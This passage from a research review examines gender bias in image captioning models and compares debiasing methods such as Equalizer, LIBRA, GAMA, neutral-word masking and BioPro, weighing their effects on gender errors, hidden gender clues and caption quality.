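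Roberts and colleagues also compared decoding rules on fully trained models, which is a fairer test. Beam search again favoured whichever pronouns were more common in the training data. These were male in translations from German and French into English, but female in translations into German, where "sie" is more common because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) studied how language models write about men and women. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-Neo openings such as "The man worked as" and generated 100 continuations with each of many decoding settings. A classifier judged how favourably each text presented the person, and another tool scored its sentiment.

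More varied settings produced more negative text, with correlations above 0.83, but smaller differences between groups. At the least varied temperature setting, 26.6% of GPT-2's texts about men and 15.6% of those about women were unfavourable. At the most varied, the figures were 32.9% and 28.1%. The gap shrank from 11.0 to 4.8 percentage points only because unfavourable texts about women increased more than those about men, so reporting the gap alone would make this look like an improvement.

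For some pairs of groups, the decoding setting changed which group the model described more favourably. Dhamala and colleagues therefore recommend that bias studies always report their decoding settings.

Neither study's findings apply directly to captions. A German sentence often indicates the person's gender, as do openings such as "The man worked as". A captioner must infer gender from the picture, and can usually write "person" instead. No study seems to have run one captioner with both beam search and sampling and compared the gender words. Nair and colleagues' 13 captioners and the nine from 2022 differ in design and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of decoding.

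### Sabir and Padró's remark about diverse captions

In an appendix to *Women Wearing Lipstick*, Sabir and Padró write that BERT has difficulty predicting the right gender when the caption is "more/less diverse", because it then has less or more context. This remark is not evidence on whether more varied captions show less gender skew.

The remark is about how BERT predicts a hidden gender word, not how the captioner chooses its words. If the caption reads "a [hidden] standing outside", BERT has almost no context. A longer caption provides more, but a single word such as "couch" can still lead to a wrong prediction. Sabir and Padró argue that their Gender Score depends less on the wording because it also uses the detected objects.

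The remark describes a problem with both more and less diverse captions, so it doesn't predict that more varied captions have less skew. The paper doesn't measure diversity in either case. It supports the claim with examples and doesn't compare BERT's accuracy on varied and repetitive captions.

### Are there figures for all four models?

No published study seems to report both gender skew and caption diversity for ViLBERT, OSCAR, BLIP and BLIP-2. Sabir and Padró's study is the only one found that measures skew in all four models. The diversity figures come from other studies, which used different pictures and decoding settings, and there are none for OSCAR.

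After fine-tuning on COCO, BLIP produced captions for web pictures with 43% more distinct three-word sequences than BLIP-2's, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Yet the two models have almost the same gender skew on COCO, at 66.8% and 66.1%. This doesn't suggest that variety lowers skew, but one pair of models is very little evidence, especially since variety and skew were measured on different pictures.

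Sabir and Padró have made their code and data public, so counting the different words in the captions they used may be fairly easy. Even with complete figures, four models would be too few to show whether more varied captions have less gender skew. A correlation across four points has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, and the models differ in many ways besides the variety of their captions.

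Testing a single model would be more informative. Researchers could have BLIP caption the same COCO pictures with beam search and with several sampling thresholds, then count the distinct words, gender words and gender errors at each setting. Reporting recall would show whether the captions had also become more detailed. If the calculation above is right, sampling should lower the skew and raise the error rate, and most of the change should come from pictures where the person's gender is hard to see.

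## Can the skew be reduced without making captions poorer?

Researchers have reduced gender errors and stereotyped wording with only a small loss in caption quality, but most methods reduce one kind of bias and leave another unchanged or make it worse. A captioner that gets better at recognising gender can put more clues to gender in the rest of the caption. Methods that favour neutral words also remove gender even when the picture shows it clearly. The four main models' gender skew is already close to the share of men in the pictures, so most of this work targets errors and associations rather than the overall skew.

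### Equalizer

Equalizer, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds two losses to the usual cross-entropy loss. It needs an outline of each person in the training pictures.

The appearance confusion loss applies to copies of the pictures with the person blanked out. At the position of the gender word, it is

|p("woman") − p("man")|

This is zero when the model finds both words equally likely. The model should not infer from the umbrella that the hidden person under it is a woman.

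The confident loss applies to the full picture. If the human caption has "woman", the loss is

p("man") / (p("woman") + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the loss is 0.4. Moving probability from "man" to "person" lowers it further, so the model can remain cautious.

Burns and colleagues tested Equalizer on NIC, an older captioner. The table shows how often captions of women and men had the right gender word, the wrong one or none.

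| Training | Women: right | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: right | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% | 34% | 20% | 75% | 4% | 21% |
| Gender words count ten times | 61% | 30% | 10% | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Equalizer | 57% | 13% | 30% | 59% | 5% | 36% |

Equalizer cut the errors on women by more than half. It also made the model name men's gender less often, without reducing the few errors on men. Giving gender words more weight in training mostly made the model name a gender more often, and training on equal numbers of men and women had almost no effect. With Equalizer, the METEOR score for caption quality fell from 25.2 to 24.3. Burns and colleagues suggest that captions score lower when they use neutral words where people wrote gendered ones.

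In 2022, Hirota and colleagues tested Equalizer again. Gender error fell from 12.9% to 7.7%, and the gender skew fell from 74% to 66%. Caption quality barely changed, with CIDEr falling from 84.4 to 83.0. But LIC rose from 7.2 to 11.8, so the words other than the gender word revealed more about gender. LIC also rose by 3.2 and 5.5 points with the two other language encoders they tried.

They explain this by suggesting that the effort to predict gender correctly leads the model to add words associated with that gender, even for things that aren't in the picture. Another explanation is that the model associates the same words with each gender as before, but now identifies people's gender correctly more often. LIC compares the classifier's guess with the annotated gender. If a captioner calls a woman "a man" and adds "in a suit", the added words mislead the classifier and lower the score, whereas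 getting her gender right and adding "in a dress" raises it.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose each caption contains one clue, which fits the caption's gender word 75% of the time. With an error rate of 12.9%, the clue fits the person's annotated gender in 0.75 × 0.871 + 0.25 × 0.129 = 68.6% of captions. With an error rate of 7.7%, the figure is 71.2%. If the classifier's confidence matches these rates, its score rises from 47.0 to 50.6. The measured scores were 46.7 and 51.3. The 75% was chosen to match the starting score, but the size of the calculated increase suggests that better gender words alone could account for much of the measured one.

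### Guided attention

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, tried to direct a captioner's attention to the person without using outlines. Their starting point was an older model that gives each part of the picture a weight whenever it chooses a word. Training runs in two passes:

1. The model captions the picture, and the procedure records which regions had the most weight for the gender word.
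2. The procedure erases those regions, changes the gender words in the human caption to neutral ones, and trains the model to predict this neutral caption from what remains.

If the model based "man" on a laptop, the laptop is now missing and harder for the model to mention, so the loss is high. If the model used the person's appearance instead, the laptop is still there to describe. A second version also uses outlines for 10% of the training pictures.

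The test set had 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, chosen so that most objects appear about equally often with both. Errors on women fell from 25.1% to 16.9%, and to 13.1% with the outlines, while errors on men stayed at about 4%. The share of neutral captions fell from 33% to 19% for men and hardly changed for women, so the method, unlike Equalizer, didn't reduce errors by using more neutral words. CIDEr dropped from 95.1 to 93.7, or to 94.6 with the outlines.

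The method shifted the model's attention less than its name suggests. The share of attention on the person rose from 23% to 26%, or 30% with the outlines, so most of the attention was still elsewhere.

The study also shows that higher quality scores can come with more gender errors. When Tang and colleagues trained three other captioners directly on CIDEr, their scores rose, but errors on women increased by 5.1 percentage points on average. A fourth captioner made fewer errors on women and more on men.

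### LIBRA, an editor trained on biased captions

LIBRA corrects a captioner's output without changing the captioner. In *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) made human captions more biased, then trained a second model to recover the originals.

The procedure makes the biased captions in two ways. In the first, a classifier predicts the gender from a caption with the gender word masked. If the prediction is wrong, the rest of the caption fits the other gender's stereotype, so the procedure swaps the gender word to match. For example, "a woman in a tie" would become "a man in a tie". In the second, the language model T5 replaces about 15% of the other words, and the procedure keeps a new caption only if its gender is clearly easier to predict than before. Some captions get both treatments.

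The editor receives the picture and a biased caption with 20% of its words hidden, and learns to restore the human original. Afterwards it can edit captions from any model. Hirota and colleagues applied it to nine captioners, five of which are shown here:

| Captioner | Gender error, % | LIC | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 23.6 → 5.7 | 0.5 → −0.3 | 58.3 → 72.0 | 65.2 → 71.7 |
| SAT | 9.1 → 3.9 | −0.3 → −1.4 | 94.6 → 95.9 | 72.1 → 73.6 |
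| UpDn | 5.6 → 4.5 | 4.7 → 1.5 | 115.1 → 110.1 | 73.8 → 74.6 |
| GRIT | 3.5 → 4.1 | 3.1 → 0.7 | 123.3 → 116.8 | 76.2 → 75.9 |
| OSCAR | 3.0 → 4.6 | 2.4 → 0.3 | 119.8 → 113.1 | 75.8 → 75.7 |

(The LIC values are much lower than in the 2022 study, where OSCAR scored 9.2, so they are only comparable with each other.)

LIBRA lowered LIC for all nine captioners. On one version of NIC, Equalizer raised LIC from 1.4 to 6.8, while LIBRA lowered it to 0.4 and made fewer gender errors than Equalizer. So a method can reduce gender errors without adding clues to gender in the rest of the caption.

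LIBRA made weak captioners better and the strongest ones slightly worse. After editing, all nine had error rates between 3.9% and 5.7%, regardless of their original rates. This suggests that the final error rate depends mostly on how well LIBRA's editor recognises gender, and OSCAR was already better at that than the editor.

Some of OSCAR's advantage came from stereotyped guesses. In one picture, a skateboarder is too hard to see for anyone to judge their gender. OSCAR wrote "man", which counted as correct because it matched the annotation, while LIBRA changed it to "girl". The same stereotyping leads OSCAR to call a female surfer a man.

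It is hard to judge how much worse OSCAR's captions became, because CIDEr fell by 6.7 points while CLIPScore hardly changed. Hirota and colleagues argue that scores based on human captions are higher when a model copies the human habit of describing men and women differently. In their example, LIBRA edited a caption of a man in front of a truck, changing "standing" to "posing", a word people use mostly for women. The caption's BLEU-4 score dropped from 79.6 to 47.5, while its CLIPScore rose. However, CLIPScore has gender associations of its own, so it isn't a neutral measure.

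Some edits also remove detail. LIBRA changed a tennis player's "short skirt" to a "tennis outfit", which reveals less about gender but describes the picture less precisely.

### GAMA describes the scene first

*Think Before You Act* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMA, which captions a picture in two steps. The first model produces a long description of the scene, with training that discourages information about gender. A second model then writes the caption from the picture and this description. The full description is meant to make the second model rely less on which objects usually appear with men or women.

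The first model learned from about 507,000 pictures and the descriptions people spoke while moving a mouse over what they were describing. One part of the training replaced gender words with a placeholder. An additional loss pulled the model's internal features towards a version with the gender information removed.

On the COCO pictures used to test LIBRA, GAMA had a gender error of 3.4%, an LIC of −1.1 and a CIDEr of 115.1, compared with 4.6%, 0.3 and 113.1 for OSCAR with LIBRA. OSCAR without correction had fewer gender errors (3.0%) and a higher CIDEr (119.8) than either, but its captions contained more clues to gender.

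It's unclear how much of GAMA's result comes from describing the scene first. When Zhang and colleagues removed that stage, gender error rose only to 3.6% and LIC to −0.9. When they instead removed the training that hides gender, error fell slightly to 3.1%, while LIC rose to 0.5. Even with that training, 56% of the descriptions still contained gender words, compared with 62% without it. They report no version with both parts removed, so some of the low bias could come from the underlying model.

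Both parts did reduce invented objects. About 11% of GAMA's captions mentioned something that wasn't in the picture, compared with 12% to 13% when either part was missing.

Zhang and colleagues also tested guided attention with the outlines. It had an error rate of 5.9% and an LIC of 1.4, while SAT, which has the same basic design, had an error rate of 9.1% and an LIC of −0.3 in the LIBRA study. This looks like a weaker form of Equalizer's trade-off, but an LIC difference of 1.7 could be due to chance.

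### Writing "person" instead

A captioner that always writes "person" can't get anyone's gender wrong. Yang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Masking Latent Gender Knowledge for Debiasing Image Captioning*, tested this approach on BLIP. They kept BLIP's weights fixed and multiplied each image vector by a trained matrix θ before it reached the text decoder:

new vector = θ × old vector

θ starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. During training, the procedure reverses the learning signal for gender words, so θ changes in whatever way makes those words harder to predict. It also trains on copies of the captions with neutral words, and a penalty keeps θ close to the identity matrix so that other information survives.

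Yang and colleagues compared this mask with two simpler methods, a list of rules that replaces gender words in BLIP's finished captions and a GPT model that rewrites them. All the figures are CIDEr scores:

| Captions | All pictures | Pictures with people |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 136.7 | 132.3 |
| BLIP with the mask | 131.3 | 123.0 |
| BLIP with replacement rules | 125.9 | 109.6 |
| BLIP with GPT rewriting | 99.6 | n/a |

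They report that the mask replaces more than 99% of gender words, but their table suggests about 95%. The mask made 20.7% of captions neutral, while the rules, which are designed to catch every gender word, made 21.8% neutral.

The drop in CIDEr overstates how much worse the captions become, because the human reference captions contain "man" and "woman", and a caption with "person" loses points even if it is otherwise perfect. A fairer test would use human references with neutral words. Still, the mask scored higher than the rules, which can leave awkward phrases such as "little child" in place of "little girl". At a quarter of its full strength, the mask removed some gender words without lowering quality scores.

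Neutral wording removes gender errors, but not stereotypes in the rest of the caption. "A person in a white dress" still suggests a woman. Yang and colleagues report a large drop in bias amplification, but that measure counts how often objects appear with gender words, so it improves automatically when those words are removed. LIC masks gender words, so it would be a good way to check whether the rest of the caption had changed, but Yang and colleagues didn't calculate it because they considered it a measure of generated gender words.

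### Who wants the gender word?

Yang and colleagues argue that gendered words can exclude non-binary people, for whom neither "man" nor "woman" is right. A neutral caption avoids this, but a blind reader learns less about the people in the picture.

*Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) is a study of visually impaired people who use Be My AI, an app that describes pictures. Participants appreciated details about people, including gender, age, hair and ethnicity, but eight had problems with how accurately or sensitively the app described people, particularly their gender and age. One suggested "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman".

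That participant still wanted people described, but by the visible features behind a judgement rather than by the judgement itself. A captioner could likewise mention someone's hair and clothes without naming a gender. Readers would then infer the gender themselves, and could be wrong. Such a caption might also have a high LIC, because hair and clothes are strong clues to gender.

The people in the pictures may want different things from a caption than its readers do. The debiasing studies don't help show whether this is so, because their gender labels don't come from the people shown.

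### BioPro and unclear pictures

*BioPro*, from December 2025, is a compromise that tries to remove gendered words only when the picture doesn't show the person's gender. It doesn't require retraining the captioner.

The method starts with 5,000 pairs of synthetic pictures that are nearly identical except for the person's gender. Subtracting the model's internal vectors for one picture from those for the other leaves mostly information about gender. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the main directions U in these differences. BioPro then removes whatever part of a new picture's vector h lies along those directions:

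h′ = h − UUᵀh

For example, if h is (3, 4) and the gender direction is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). Pictures in which a person's gender is clear usually have a larger component in the main gender direction, so BioPro skips this step if that component exceeds a threshold.

The tests used two versions of LLaVA and the COCO pictures labelled either "unsure" or with a clear gender. The table shows the percentage of captions that contain a gendered word, which should fall only for the "unsure" pictures.

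| Method | LLaVA-1.5: unclear | LLaVA-1.5: clear | LLaVA-NeXT: unclear | LLaVA-NeXT: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| Prompt, first wording | 21.8 | 61.8 | 8.3 | 48.9 |
| Prompt, second wording | 16.3 | 54.9 | 7.1 | 38.7 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 69.0 | 93.4 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 |
| BioPro without the threshold | 20.3 | 61.9 | 11.3 | 55.5 |

The two prompts told the model not to assign a gender when the picture was ambiguous. They worked better than BioPro on ambiguous pictures, but removed far more gendered words from clear ones. LIBRA made the problem much worse, probably because it learned to restore human captions that always named a gender. BioPro hardly changed caption quality. METEOR stayed within 0.002 of the original and CLIP's score within 0.001.

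BioPro is less selective than it sounds. On LLaVA-1.5, it removed the gendered word from about 36% of the unclear captions that had one, but also from 14% of the clear ones. COCO has about three times as many clear pictures as unclear ones. For every unclear caption that lost its gendered word, nearly three clear captions lost theirs, and on LLaVA-NeXT more than seven did. The clear captions then leave out information that matters to someone who wants to know who is in the picture.

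The test doesn't check whether a gendered word is correct, and it doesn't measure clues in the rest of the caption. In one example, BioPro changed "a young man" on a skateboard to "a person", so the caption lost his apparent age as well.

### Chatbots and fashion pictures

*Revealing Gender Bias in Language Models through Fashion Image Captioning* (Villalba-Oses, Muñoz-Garcia and Consuegra-Ayala, 2025) tested how ChatGPT (with GPT-4o), Copilot and Grok describe fashion pictures when the prompt doesn't mention gender. ChatGPT and Grok often assigned a gender and reinforced stereotypes, while Copilot wrote neutral captions more often.

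Grok made the fewest gender errors, but it consistently named a gender even when the cues were ambiguous, so a low error rate doesn't show that a model is cautious. Fashion pictures are also a special case because their captions have to describe the clothes, which may leave little doubt about the person's gender even without a gendered word.

### Tests on the four models and on diversity

LIBRA's editor has been applied to OSCAR's captions, and Yang and colleagues applied their mask to BLIP. Cabello and colleagues tried gender-neutral pretraining on BLIP but did not test captioning. The GAMA study used BLIP-2 only as a comparison in a pronoun test, and *BioPro* used it to judge the gender of people in generated pictures. No one seems to have tested these methods on ViLBERT's captions.

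There is even less evidence on diversity. The papers that introduced these methods report bias and quality, but apparently not vocabulary size, Div-2 or Self-CIDEr. Among the later tests, only the 2022 study by Hirota and colleagues reports any of these measures, and it plots the vocabulary of NIC with Equalizer without giving a number.

Quality scores such as CIDEr and BLEU can't fill this gap, because they reward common wording. Neutral wording should shrink the vocabulary a little, since "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" become "person" or "child". LIBRA could have a larger effect, because the same editor rewrites every model's captions. That might add variety to the output of a repetitive captioner such as NIC, but it could also make OSCAR's captions more like other models'.
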